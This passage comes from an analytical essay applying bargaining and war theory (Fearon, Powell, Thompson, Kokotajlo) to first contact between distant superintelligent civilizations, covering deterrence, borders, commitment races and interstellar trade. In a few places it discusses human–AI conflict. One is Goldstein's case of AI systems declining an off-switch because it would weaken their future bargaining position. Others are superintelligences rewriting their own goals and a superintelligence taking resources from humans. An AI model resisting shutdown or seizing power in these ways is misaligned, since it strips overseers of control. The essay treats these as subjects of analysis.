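Once the threshold is crossed, some belief about strangers would make striking the worse choice, but an agent with good reason to reject that belief could still reasonably strike. If strangers never helped and behaved the same way whatever the agent did, striking the known aggressor would still be at least as good as doing nothing. Even if the neighbour is certain to return cooperation, cooperating is sure to be better than doing nothing over sixty steps only while w is below 0.459. Dam writes that the results "recommend no course".

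Unseen agents can even make a strike beneficial by accident. In another of Dam's examples, a strong attacker has already found the agent and will attack if the agent does nothing. A strike would reveal the agent to a second, much weaker attacker, which would attack before the strong one. The strong attacker, less sure that its target would still be there, would then use its only attack elsewhere. The agent expects to survive for 1.97 of seven steps if it does nothing and 4.87 if it strikes. The example shows why Dam doesn't conclude that uncertainty always favours restraint, though few agents would plan around such a coincidence.

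Dam's formula is more useful for the fear premium when the neighbour probably isn't an aggressor. If a rival thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent is like the aggressor in the example and a 99 per cent chance that it is harmless, striking now gains the rival only 0.007 of a step over two later steps, and the threshold for w drops to 0.8 per cent. A rival that thought strangers might punish a strike or reward restraint would then need to be more than 99 per cent sure that no stranger would act to justify striking. This gives the rival a much stronger reason for caution than in the known-aggressor case, although it depends on the rival taking the possibility of such strangers seriously.

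### Civilizations played by language models

In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views*, Xue, Jin and colleagues (2024) also simulated first contact, using large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, to run civilizations in a simulation called CosmoAgent. Each civilization has five resources: military capability, technology, production, consumption and storage. In every round, its model chooses how to develop these resources and how to treat the other civilizations. It can express friendliness, propose or reject cooperation, or launch a war of annihilation. Messages take more rounds to reach more distant civilizations, so every decision relies on old information.

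The design largely determines whether anyone strikes first. Xue and colleagues give every civilization one of three outlooks: pacifism, militarism (a belief in pre-emptive aggression) or isolationism (a preference for hiding). A second model checks each decision against the civilization's outlook and can send it back. A militarist that attacks first is therefore acting on its assigned outlook, and its attack is no evidence that fear would drive a peaceful civilization to war. A civilization's choice to change its outlook when that looks useful is more informative, but it can only switch to one of the other two.

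The language models are another limitation. They date from 2024 or earlier, and Xue and colleagues added the checking model because such systems could give inconsistent or illogical answers in long, complex situations. Three of the four civilizations in their illustration are the Trisolarans from Liu's novels, the Zerg from the video game StarCraft and the Borg from Star Trek, all invaders in the original stories. A model that had learned about them from its training text might just copy their behaviour in those stories.

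### What would make a rival less afraid

A small agent that wants to lower σ has to convince its neighbour that it will stay small and peaceful. Promises do little, because a hostile civilization would make the same ones. Korhonen thinks that little short of a physical visit could verify what a distant civilization claims. The agent could therefore let the rival station a probe in the home system to watch and report back. The reports would arrive years out of date, but the rival would no longer have to take the agent's word. The probe would add little to what the rival could already see of a planet on a known orbit, but it might find the hidden weapons the agent needs for retaliation.

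Regular contact can also support restraint if both sides are patient. Ou considers civilizations that deal with each other repeatedly and answer any attack by attacking from then on. In each round a civilization gets w if both hold back, g if it strikes while the other holds back, and p if both strike, with g the largest and p the smallest. Restraint then lasts if

rτ ≤ ln((g − p)/(g − w)),

where τ is the time a message takes to go there and back and r is the rate at which the civilization discounts the future. If g, w and p are 3, 2 and 0, the right-hand side is about 1.1. Neighbours 200 light-years apart could then keep the peace if they discounted the future by less than about 0.27 per cent a year. At 3 per cent a year, they would have to be within about 18 light-years of each other. A superintelligence that plans for billions of years could meet the stricter condition, but the argument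 requires the victim to survive the first attack and strike back, and an agent with one fragile planet might not.

Visible restraint is more convincing if a hostile civilization would have to give up a lot to show it. In Ou's model, a signal separates peaceful civilizations from hostile ones when a peaceful sender gives up no more than trust is worth, while a hostile sender would have to give up at least that much. Staying at home looks like a good signal, because an agent with a local goal loses almost nothing by it, while an expansionist would lose the territory it wants. But a patient expansionist could stay at home for a while and expand later. If its frontier moves at half the speed of light, a million-year pause loses it only half a million light-years, whereas frontiers in Hanson and colleagues' model travel hundreds of millions of light-years before they meet. An agent that had plainly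 stayed at home for several hundred million years would be much more believable, provided the rival was confident that it had no hidden colonies.

Disarming would be a clearer signal but would weaken the agent's ability to retaliate. The agent could instead give up the machines that would let it grow, such as self-copying probes, and keep weapons that can't reproduce. This would reduce the largest part of σ, the fear that the agent will one day become an empire, without making the agent any safer to attack.

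Witnesses could restrain both sides. If the rival believes that others would punish the agent for an unprovoked attack, it has less reason to fear one, so σ falls. The rival would also expect punishment for its own attack. In the table's example, striking would no longer be risk-dominant if it carried an additional 0.23 chance of destruction by witnesses. Ou shows that if that chance is at least q², or 0.64 in the example, waiting is better even for a civilization that is sure the other side will strike.

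*Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* applies the same reasoning to Hobbes' original version of the trap, arguing that people without a government have reason to turn on whoever attacks first. Between stars, this deters a rival only if it thinks somebody may be watching. A rival that has searched its neighbourhood for millions of years and found only the agent may decide that nobody is watching.

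## Whether a border can be negotiated and kept

A rival that expects no punishment from witnesses may still prefer a deal to a war, because fighting uses up resources the two sides could have divided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why wars happen even though two rational governments that both know a war will destroy something should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting.

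### The deals that both sides prefer to war

In Fearon's example, two sides divide $100. Either can start a war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each side. This is its disagreement point, meaning what it can expect without an agreement. The bargaining range is the set of peaceful divisions that both sides prefer to fighting, which here means any split that gives each side more than $30. In whole dollars, it runs from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31.

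In general, suppose that side A would win a war with probability p, and that fighting would cost the two sides c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub>, as fractions of the prize. Both sides then prefer peace if A's share lies in the range

from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>.

Suppose the agent and a rival both want 100 empty star systems that lie between them. The agent would win a war for them with probability 0.3, but fighting would make the agent lose the value of 10 systems and the rival the value of 15. Both therefore prefer any border that gives the agent between 20 and 45 systems to war. Their relative bargaining power determines where the border falls in that range.

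The range is as wide as the two sides' costs of war added together, so raising either side's cost widens it. In a dispute over the home system, the rival's cost includes the resources needed to break through the defences and the retaliation loss, ρ. Fearon also measures costs against what the sides could win, so a small war counts as very costly if neither side wants much from the other. Two civilizations that each care only about their own star would have a very wide range.

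Since a deal always exists in this model, a theory of war has to explain why the sides fail to reach it. Fearon gives three reasons. The sides may have private information and a motive to bluff about it. They may face a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the motive and the power to break it. Or the prize may be indivisible, though Fearon finds this explanation less convincing.

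### Secrets and bluffs

A war can start because both sides overrate their chances. If each were certain of winning the $100, each would expect $80 from fighting, and no split could satisfy both. But Fearon argues that rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a disagreement must come from something that one side knows and the other doesn't.

Even if the sides agree on the odds, they can still fight because one doesn't know how much the other minds fighting. Suppose the odds are even, and the rival makes a single demand that the agent must accept or resist. The rival knows only that war would cost the agent between 0 and 0.4 of the prize, with every value equally likely. If war would cost the rival 0.1, its best demand under Fearon's formula is 0.65 of the prize. An agent whose cost is below 0.15 will fight, so the chance of war is 37.5 per cent. The rival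 accepts this risk because its expected payoff is about 0.56 of the prize, compared with 0.5 from a safe demand. The less war costs the rival, the more risk it will run, and at a cost near zero the chance of war approaches 50 per cent.

The agent can't avoid this by announcing that it is ready to fight, because it would make the same announcement if it weren't ready. Fearon shows that such announcements change neither the demand nor the risk of war. Building weapons or mobilizing troops is more convincing, but can itself make war more likely. Fearon also notes that small peoples, such as the Finns and the Chechens, may fight losing wars to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue. An agent with only one home would have no use for that reputation after losing.

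Some information loses its value once the other side has it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't convince the Russians without revealing how it planned to win. An agent that relies on a hidden fleet for retaliation has the same problem.

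The closest analysis of bargaining between very different minds is the philosopher Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability whose goals clash with theirs. Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be unfamiliar, and there would be no earlier war between them to learn from. They might also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Much of this would be true at first contact, where each side's information would also be years or centuries out of date.

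Better information doesn't always lead to peace, however. Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that Britain became less uncertain about Hitler's aims during 1939, and went to war because it had become surer that it faced an opponent it would rather fight than satisfy. Two civilizations that learned everything about each other might still discover a commitment problem that honesty couldn't solve.

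### Whether one star can be divided

A goal tied to one star seems to create an indivisible stake, since an agent that wants its home system untouched may get nothing from keeping half of it. Fearon doubts that many disputes are really like this, because the sides can usually add something else to the deal, as when the United States paid France for Louisiana. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did for construction contracts to avoid wars between families.

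An agent that cares only about its home system is in a strong position to negotiate a border if it already holds other territory. Suppose it holds 100 systems, including its home, and a rival that values them all equally would win a war for them with probability 0.9. If the war would use up five systems' worth of the rival's resources, the rival can expect a net gain of 85 systems by fighting. The agent can offer it the other 99, which is 14 more than it expects from war, and keep its home. A local goal therefore makes a border easier to agree on, because the agent can give up the other territory without losing anything it values for its own sake.

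An agent with only one system has less to offer a rival, but it may still have something. The Earth catches about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If the agent wants only to preserve a planet like the Earth, it could give a rival nearly all of its star's energy and keep the planet unchanged. But its defences may depend on that energy, so the rival could later demand the planet too.

Even if the goal covers every object in the system, leaving nothing to share, Powell shows that both sides would do better to draw lots than to fight. Suppose the agent would keep its home in a war with probability 0.3, and the war would destroy a fifth of the home's value. Taking the home's value as 1, fighting is worth 0.24 to the agent and 0.56 to the rival. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth 0.3 to the agent and 0.7 to the rival. Powell compares this to binding arbitration, which spares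 both parties the expense of a trial.

Nothing would bind the loser of the draw to surrender. An agent that lost could still fight for its home with a 0.3 chance of success, and it would fight because it would value surrender at zero. A rival that expected this would have no reason to draw lots. Powell concludes that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. The agent could make its surrender automatic before the draw, but the rival would then have to be sure that the agent couldn't interfere with the mechanism.

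A frightened rival wants safety, which the agent cannot provide by offering territory, so the two would have to bargain over the agent's power to do harm. Goldstein discusses a similar case in which humans want AI systems to accept an off-switch. If the AI systems agreed, they would become weaker and could expect worse terms in the next negotiation. The agent would face the same risk if it gave up its ships.

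### When one side is growing faster

Fearon explains the simplest commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and neither can credibly promise not to. This is worse than the Hobbesian trap, where each side would wait if it trusted the other, because here trust makes an attack more tempting. Playing the game repeatedly doesn't help either, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

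Two civilizations that each live on one planet could both have a large advantage from striking first. If either would win with probability 0.9 by striking first and 0.1 by being struck, no border will keep both from attacking unless their combined costs of war exceed 0.8 of the value of the prize. Retaliation by forces that survive the first strike could make the costs that high.

Powell shows that a change in the balance of power can have the same effect even without any advantage in striking first. Suppose that one side is growing, so that the other's chance of winning a war will soon fall by Δ, and that war would permanently destroy a share d of the prize. If both sides care a great deal about the future, the declining side will fight now when

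Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left-hand side is what the declining side gains by fighting before its odds get worse. The right-hand side is the surplus from peace, which is all the two sides have to make waiting worthwhile. The rising side would like to secure peace by promising to accept a smaller share later, but both sides know it will want to renegotiate once it is strong. Fearon adds that the declining side fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept, even if it doesn't fear a later attack.

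| Share of the prize that war destroys for good | Drop in the chance of winning beyond which the declining side fights |
|---|---|
| One millionth | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 10% | 11 percentage points |
| 20% | 25 percentage points |
| 30% | 43 percentage points |
| 50% | No drop is large enough |

The first row may be the most relevant to agents that plan for billions of years. If a war used up a thousand years of output from the disputed territory, and the winner then held that territory for a billion years, the war would destroy only a millionth of the territory's output over that time. Almost any shift in power would then be a reason to fight. A war that does permanent damage, such as destroying planets, is a better deterrent to a patient civilization than one that causes only a temporary loss of output.

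Patience also makes slow changes dangerous. Suppose the odds of winning a war shift over a million years. Even if the rising side handed over everything the disputed territory produced in that time, this would be only a thousandth of what the territory would produce in a billion years. The rising side therefore can't compensate the other side for the shift, even though it is extremely slow by human standards.

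The agent that stays at home is likely to be the declining side. Suppose a civilization that has stopped at 1,000 stars meets an expanding one of the same size. If the expander doubles the radius of its territory, it will have about 8,000 stars. If the odds of winning matched each side's share of the stars, the stationary civilization's chance would fall from 50 to 11 per cent. According to the table, it should attack at once if war would destroy 20 per cent of the prize, but not if it would destroy 30 per cent. An agent that already faces a far larger rival has no such reason to attack, because its odds can hardly get worse.

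The odds would depend less on numbers if defenders had a strong advantage. Growth would then shift the odds less and war would waste more, and both effects favour peace in Powell's inequality. New technology could still change the balance of power. Goldstein thinks AI systems could gain power over humans quickly, because they improve as developers use more data and computing power, may acquire new abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. He suggests limiting how fast their abilities grow. Two old superintelligences with nothing left to invent would not have this problem. Neither could grow much if neighbours had also claimed all the space around them, as in Hanson and colleagues' model, where civilisations stop expanding where they meet.

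Moving the border can also change the balance of power. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press them for more, and the two countries fought a destructive war. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which such a war never happens if each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly, because the sides can keep adjusting the border. A sudden jump in the odds can cause a war. If the side that gives up territory sets the terms, the jump has to be as large as the drop in the table. If the side that demands territory sets the terms, a jump of any size can be enough when both sides are very patient.

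Borders between stars are likely to move in jumps, because the natural unit of territory is a whole star system. The stars nearest the agent are a rival's best bases, so giving up even one could greatly change the odds in a war. Distance also makes cheating easier. If a rival 200 light-years away breaks an agreement to limit its growth and then doubles its industry every century, it will be four times as strong when the agent first sees the evidence and 16 times as strong by the time any response can reach it.

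### What makes a border last

Anders Sandberg, who worked with Armstrong on the estimate of how easily probes could reach other galaxies, discussed stable borders in a Foresight Institute talk, *Game Theory of Cooperating w. Extraterrestrial Intelligence & Future Civilizations*. The conditions he lists as likely to prevent war in space are flat borders between civilizations with nearly equal technology, an advantage for defenders, and scorched-earth strategies, in which the losing side destroys what the winner came for. He doesn't think mutual assured destruction works on very large scales.

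Flat borders might matter because each side has similar resources behind the border. Two civilizations meet along a flat border if they start expanding at the same time and expand at the same speed. If one starts earlier, the border bends around the latecomer. An agent that stays at home has the worst border, a small sphere with the rival on every side.

If the agent wants to preserve a planet, it can make only a limited scorched-earth threat. It could threaten to wreck everything else in the system that a greedy rival might want, but destroying the planet would defeat its own goal. The threat is useless against a frightened rival, which would be happy to see the system in ruins.

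Both sides also need to know where the border is. Schelling argued that limits in war tend to hold at conspicuous places, which he called focal points. An island's shoreline is a good example, because crossing the water is an unmistakable step, while any line drawn across the island would seem arbitrary. Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would lack such shared limits. If AI systems spared human cities and civilians, there might be no AI equivalents for humans to spare in return, and the AI systems' computers might be inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica.

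A star system is much like an island, with light-years of nearly empty space around it. An agent with only one would therefore be better placed than Goldstein's AI systems to propose a border that a stranger could recognize. But it would still lack the symmetry that Goldstein thinks limits need, because a rival with trillions of star systems could destroy the agent's only one and the agent couldn't do comparable damage in return.

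Guarding the border can itself become a reason for war. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might cost so much that the United States would have to consider starting a war instead. Powell's model supports this reasoning. If two patient sides together spend 10 per cent of their resources on defence for ever, and a war would destroy only 8 per cent, at least one of them prefers war. An agent with a local goal loses little by arming, since it has no other use for its resources, but its rival could put what it spends guarding against the agent to other uses. War would save the rival less if it had to stay armed against strangers anyway.

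Powell also examines a government that fights for its own benefit. Suppose a faction has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90 per cent chance if it wins a war. Whoever holds power gets nine tenths of the civilization's resources, and the others get one tenth. If the war would succeed with probability 0.8 and destroy a fifth of the prize, the faction expects about 0.52 of the prize from fighting. It expects only 0.5 from peace, even if its civilization receives the whole prize without a fight, so no border would satisfy it. Since distant colonies would probably make their own decisions about war, the agent may have to negotiate with whichever faction runs the nearest one.

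### What superintelligences could do that states cannot

Governments can't prove what they would do in a crisis, but two superintelligences could send each other copies of their programs. Each could run the other's copy through thousands of simulated crises to see when it would fight, which would remove much of the uncertainty that makes bluffing possible. Each would still need to know that the copy matched the program commanding the other's ships, and that no other program controlled hidden forces. A radio message can't prove this, because the sender chooses what it contains.

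The rival would therefore still need a probe in the agent's home system. To keep the agent's weapons hidden, the probe could answer a single question, such as whether the agent has enough hidden ships to destroy a planet, and then delete everything else it learned. But the agent could capture the probe and forge its reports, and a rival 200 light-years away might take centuries to find out. Sending a copy of itself is also risky for the sender, because whoever holds the copy can search for the harshest demand the original would accept.

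Conditional commitments deal with the problem of future strength more directly. The agent could bind itself never to settle beyond its home system as long as the rival kept its ships at least 10 light-years away. Classical European diplomacy had a similar practice. Fearon notes that states that gained territory were expected to let others gain too, which reduced the incentive to attack them. A superintelligence could go further by building a limit on growth into its own goals, along the lines of Bostrom's suggestion for keeping promises. The commitment works only if the agent can't rewrite itself and the rival can confirm this.

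Because messages would take years to arrive, each side would have to rely on old information about whether the other was still meeting the conditions. Sandberg points out that deals are harder to make when the parties can't act simultaneously. If both agreed to dismantle their weapons, whoever finished first would be defenceless while it waited to hear from the other. They could reduce the danger by disarming in 100 equal steps, so that neither side would be more than one step ahead. With a neighbour 200 light-years away and one exchange of messages for each step, this would take 40,000 years. That is a short time for an agent that plans billions of years ahead, but the balance of power would have to stay roughly stable in the meantime.

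The two sides could also hand everything over to a new agent whose goal combines theirs. If both then shut down, neither would be left to break the deal. This would suit an agent with a local goal very well. Suppose the successor gives some weight to keeping the home system intact and the rest to using as many of the rival's ten trillion stars as possible. Leaving one system alone reduces what it can achieve on the second goal by only a ten-trillionth, so a weight slightly above one in ten trillion is enough to protect the home system.

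But both sides would have to check the successor's design and believe that the other had really shut down. Whoever kept a hidden reserve would have an enormous advantage. A successor built in the home system would also not control the rival's distant stars until the rival surrendered them, and by then the agent would have given up its own defences. A more modest version would be for the two sides to jointly build a guard for the space between them, with the sole goal of stopping ships that crossed the border. Each side would still have to worry that the other had found a way to take control of the guard.

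If the two sides can't avoid a breakdown in negotiations, they may be able to make it less harmful. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study safe Pareto improvements, in which each party negotiates through a representative and changes the representative's instructions so that, however the negotiations go, both parties do at least as well as they would have otherwise. The agent and its rival could, for example, agree to settle a failed negotiation by simulating the war and accepting the simulated result. With even odds of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the prize, each would expect 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.4.

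For this to work, each side has to verify the other's instructions, and the new instructions mustn't make either representative more willing to let the talks fail. The simulation also requires accurate information about both sides' weapons, which each side may want to hide. And if the home system is at stake, an agent that loses in the simulation, like one that loses a lottery, has strong reason to refuse to hand it over.

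A substitute target might work better against extortion. A rival could threaten to destroy the home planet unless the agent pays. To prepare for this, the agent could change its own goals so that it would pay just as much to save an otherwise worthless asteroid, and tell the rival so. A rival that wanted only payment could then threaten the asteroid instead, and if it carried out the threat, the agent would lose only the asteroid. The rival has to learn of the change and believe it before it attacks. This wouldn't help against a rival that wants the planet's matter or wants the agent dead, because threatening an asteroid would achieve neither.

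### The race to commit first

The ability to make unbreakable commitments creates its own danger. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents can get caught in a race to commit as soon as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether their current options result from someone's past malice. Such an agent will give in to a bully who can no longer back down, as long as giving in is better than fighting, which gives others a reason to commit to bullying it.

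In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and each can either commit to demanding $69 or stay flexible. If only one commits, the other accepts $31, since war is worth $30 to it. If neither commits, they split the money equally. If both commit, they fight. Committing is the better choice unless a side is more than 95 per cent sure that the other will commit. In the equilibrium where both sides choose at random, each commits 95 per cent of the time, and they go to war about 90 per cent of the time. If they could commit only to demanding $60, the chance of war would fall to 25 per cent.

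At interstellar distances, neither side can wait to see what the other does without giving it a long head start. If the two are 200 light-years apart and commit themselves less than 200 years apart, neither can know of the other's decision when it makes its own. Under relativity, observers moving at different speeds would even disagree about which decision came first. Two civilizations that discovered each other at about the same time could make incompatible demands long before either received a message.

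Some people expect a superintelligence to see this trap and avoid it, while others reply that an agent's skill at solving problems on its own doesn't guarantee skill at this one. An agent might, for instance, avoid the trap by refusing to predict the other side's behaviour until it had made its own commitment, so that the other side's threats couldn't influence it. The forum post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally relied on this idea, but its author said in April 2025 that the argument might have a fatal flaw. The author now claims only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into a disaster.

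Such a rule could base the penalty on the size of the overlap. If both sides had committed to demanding $55, they could give up $15 of the $100 and divide the remaining $85. Each would get $42.50, which is more than war would bring but less than the $50 it could have had with a fair demand. Both sides would need to adopt compatible rules before they met, however, and strangers can't agree on rules in advance. They would have to arrive at the same rule independently, or each would have to design its commitments to recognize many reasonable rules.

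An agent with a local goal has less reason to join the race, because the least it can accept is nearly everything it wants. If it commits only to keeping its home system, a rival can commit to taking everything else without conflict. Their demands conflict if the agent also insists on the nearest stars as a safeguard, or if a frightened rival insists that the agent disarm.

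## What two civilizations could trade, and whether trade protects the smaller one

A rival that gets everything it asks for in a negotiation might still take the agent's home system later, unless the agent is worth more to it alive than dead. If trade were the agent's only protection, the trade gain, τ, would have to be above 1.

### Why the strong can gain by trading with the weak

A civilization that is better at producing everything can still gain from trading with a weaker one, because trade depends on what each side gives up to produce something. This is the economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage. It is part of the reason to reject the argument that a much stronger civilization would have no use for a weaker one, since it could do everything better itself and take whatever it wanted. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, discusses this argument as people apply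 it to advanced AI, and thinks it is broadly wrong.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the theory of comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Total work without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
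| Total work with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But in the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania only 1.5. Both therefore gain if Sylvania trades hot dogs to Freedonia for two buns each. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 hot dogs, it works one hour less than if it made the hot dogs itself, and Sylvania works five hours less than if it made the buns.

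Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage shows that trading is better than having no contact, but not that it is better than stealing. Suppose Freedonia could save three hours by driving out the Sylvanians and using their land, while trade saves it only one. Then τ, the gain from trade divided by the gain from conquest, is one third, and conquest saves more. Yudkowsky argues that trade would protect the Earth only if humans could turn its sunlight into something a superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same sunlight, and he thinks it would be odd if they could. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that Ricardo compares trading with being left alone, so his theory assumes that each side is free to refuse, which horses were not.

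A commenter on that post points out that the theory also doesn't allow for workers that can copy themselves. A superintelligence that needs more workers can build them, so the agent's work is worth no more to a rival than the resources the rival would need to get the same work done elsewhere. Yudkowsky similarly argues that the billionaire Bernard Arnault wouldn't pay $77 for a cookie, however much he enjoyed it, if he could buy one for less.

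### What is worth sending between stars

The economist Paul Krugman wrote the best-known paper on interstellar trade, *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman, 2010), in 1978 as a joke, but its reasoning is sound. He asks how to calculate interest on goods that travel at nearly the speed of light, since less time passes on the ship than on the planets. He imagines a merchant who ships goods from the planet Trantor to Earth and returns with Earth goods. The merchant could have stayed home and bought a bond, which would have earned interest by Trantor's clocks. Interest must therefore be calculated using the planets' time, not the ship's.

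If interest is the only cost of shipping and competition removes all profit, the price of Earth goods relative to Trantorian goods is higher on Trantor than on Earth by a factor of

(1 + r)<sup>2N</sup>,

where r is the yearly interest rate and N is the number of years each journey takes. At 99 per cent of light speed, a ship needs 202 years to travel 200 light-years, although only about 28 years pass on board. At 1 per cent interest, the factor is about 56. At 0.01 per cent, it is only 1.04, so very patient civilizations could ignore most of this cost. They would still have to guess what their partner will want in 200 years, a problem that Krugman removes by assuming that investors forecast prices perfectly.

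Energy is a bigger obstacle for physical goods. Accelerating a kilogram to 99 per cent of light speed takes more than 20 billion times as much energy as making a kilogram of steel from ore. Accelerating it to 30 kilometres per second takes only about 20 times as much energy as making the steel, but a ship at that speed would take two million years to travel 200 light-years. In *Xenology*, Freitas (1979) calls it a fallacy that interstellar freight must be too expensive to be worthwhile, and he may be right for patient traders with slow ships. But every star system contains much the same elements, so there is little reason to ship them. Sandberg also thinks that civilizations are unlikely to trade raw materials and would exchange information or services instead.

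Information is much easier to send than goods because the receiver can build what a message describes from its own matter. *Interstellar communication. IV. Benchmarking information carriers* (2017) compares light with other message carriers, including neutrinos, gravitational waves and probes with stored data. Light is better by orders of magnitude if speed and energy use matter, while probes are better if speed doesn't matter. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) recommends probes for any archive that would take more than 100,000 years to transmit. The agent could therefore send new discoveries by laser and its historical records by slow ship.

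### Paying a partner centuries away

Hickman, in *Potential Issues for Interplanetary and Interstellar Trade*, also expects nearly all interstellar trade to be in intangible goods, and warns that the partners may have no common currency and no way to enforce debts. Marginal Revolution's *How easy would it be to trade with aliens?* (2008) raises the problem of enforcing a copyright 20 light-years away. One side also has to deliver first. If the agent sends a discovery to a civilization 200 light-years away, payment can't arrive for at least 400 years, and the buyer will already have the discovery when it decides whether to pay. Krugman proves that interest rates on two planets will become equal if people can own assets on both, but this requires each planet to honour bonds held by strangers on the other.

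The two sides could limit cheating by sending information continuously, each stopping if the other stops. If they are 200 light years apart and one side cheats, the other finds out 200 years later, and the last data the honest side sent takes another 200 years to arrive. The cheater therefore gets 400 years of information without sending any back, which is only 0.04 per cent of what it would have received over a million years. This exchange doesn't require affection. *SETI and Altruism* (Gilster and Cooper, 2020) discusses two kinds of altruism found in nature. Animals help their relatives, which would exclude aliens, but they also help those who return the favour.

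A probe in the home system could avoid the delay of trading between stars. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests that a visiting probe could trade directly with the local inhabitants, without interstellar freight costs. It could exchange stored knowledge for materials or new data, and neither side would have to wait more than a moment for the other to deliver.

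### A superintelligence that can trade or steal

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the most explicit model of when a strong party would trade. In the model, a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and it gains more by stealing unless the humans punish it. Thompson then worsens the humans' position in steps.

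| Situation | The superintelligence holds back if | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Humans can punish theft | Punishing it costs the humans less than letting it steal | Buys the zinc |
| Humans can't punish it but can move their production to a rival superintelligence | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Takes some of the zinc |
| Humans can't punish it or leave | δ(S − s) ≥ S − T | Takes some of the zinc, like a tax |
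| It has only one chance to take anything | β ≥ I/E | Pays in advance for zinc that humans have not yet produced |

In the second and third cases, the game repeats forever. The superintelligence gets S in the round when it takes everything, and s in each later round because the humans then produce less or leave. If it takes only some, it gets T in each round. The discount factor, δ, is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one. Taking some each round is worth T/(1 − δ) in total, and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Comparing the two gives the condition in the table. If S, T and s are 10, 4 and 1, the superintelligence takes only some when δ is at least two thirds. With these values, if a round lasts 400 years, the time needed to send a message 200 light-years and get a reply, it must discount the future by at most about 0.1 per cent a year.

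In the last case, humans protect themselves by producing only enough zinc for their own needs. The superintelligence can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so it pays for future production if the trade, discounted for the delay, is worth more to it than ignoring the humans. Thompson concludes that complete theft is possible only if humans can neither punish the superintelligence nor leave, and the superintelligence is impatient.

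A patient alien civilization might still steal, because Thompson's assumption that T is greater than s may not hold for it. The assumption is reasonable if the superintelligence wants the products of human work, since people who have lost everything produce less. But a rival that destroys the agent can fill the home system with its own machines, and s is then what those machines produce. If s is greater than T, the condition fails for every δ below 1. For a very patient rival, the condition reduces to T > s, meaning that a living partner produces more for the rival than a conquered system does. This is the same as τ > 1, so the model assumes what the agent needs to establish.

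The humans' other protections also change. An agent with a local goal can't move its planet to a rival protector, though it could start sending its data to another customer. It could refuse to do research until the rival paid for it, but a rival that wanted the star's energy could still take the star. Thompson's superintelligence doesn't fear the humans, so his model has no fear premium. If a rival fears the agent, trade must also be valuable enough to outweigh that fear.

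In Thompson's second and third cases, the superintelligence takes a share and pays nothing, which is bad for humans who wanted the zinc. But an agent with a local goal may want nothing from its rival except to be left alone, so paying tribute could suit it as well as fair trade, provided its home stays as it wants it.

### What an agent with one star could offer

Two agents that both want as much matter as possible can gain from trade only if they differ in what they have or in how well they produce things, because they value any given star equally. When their goals differ, they can gain even without such differences. Suppose the rival would lose 0.01 of the value of a home system by sending its ships on a detour around the agent, and the detour would make the agent much safer. In return, the agent could send a survey of the nearby stars, which the rival values at 0.05 of a home system. The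 agent would keep a copy, so it would give up almost nothing.

Only things that the rival would lose by destroying the agent count towards τ.

| What the agent could offer | Would the rival lose it by destroying the agent? | Could it get the same thing elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the region's past | Only what the agent hasn't sent yet | Probably not |
| Watching for intruders | Yes | Yes, by putting its own sentries nearby |
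| Leaving nearby stars unclaimed | No | It doesn't need to |
| Research and calculation | Yes | Yes, unless the agent thinks in unusual ways |
| Acting as a neutral go-between | Yes | Only from somebody else with no stake in the deal |
| A living planet that the rival values | Yes, if the attack destroys the planet | Not if it values that particular planet |

A promise to leave territory alone may be valuable in border negotiations, but it adds nothing to τ because killing the agent would also stop it from claiming that territory.

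An agent with a local goal is unusually well suited to being a go-between. If two expanding civilizations don't trust each other enough to deliver first, each could send its half of an exchange to the agent, which would forward both halves once it had received them. An expander in that position might keep both halves, but this agent would have less use for them. However, both civilizations would have to believe that the agent's goal really was local, and each might worry that the other would seize the agent.

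The living planet may be the agent's strongest asset, because the rival can value its existence without receiving anything from it. If both want the planet to exist, their interests already agree. But the rival might be satisfied with a detailed recording, or might think it could look after the planet better itself. If the rival wanted to improve the planet, that would not reassure an agent that wanted it to stay wild.

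### How large the trade gain could be

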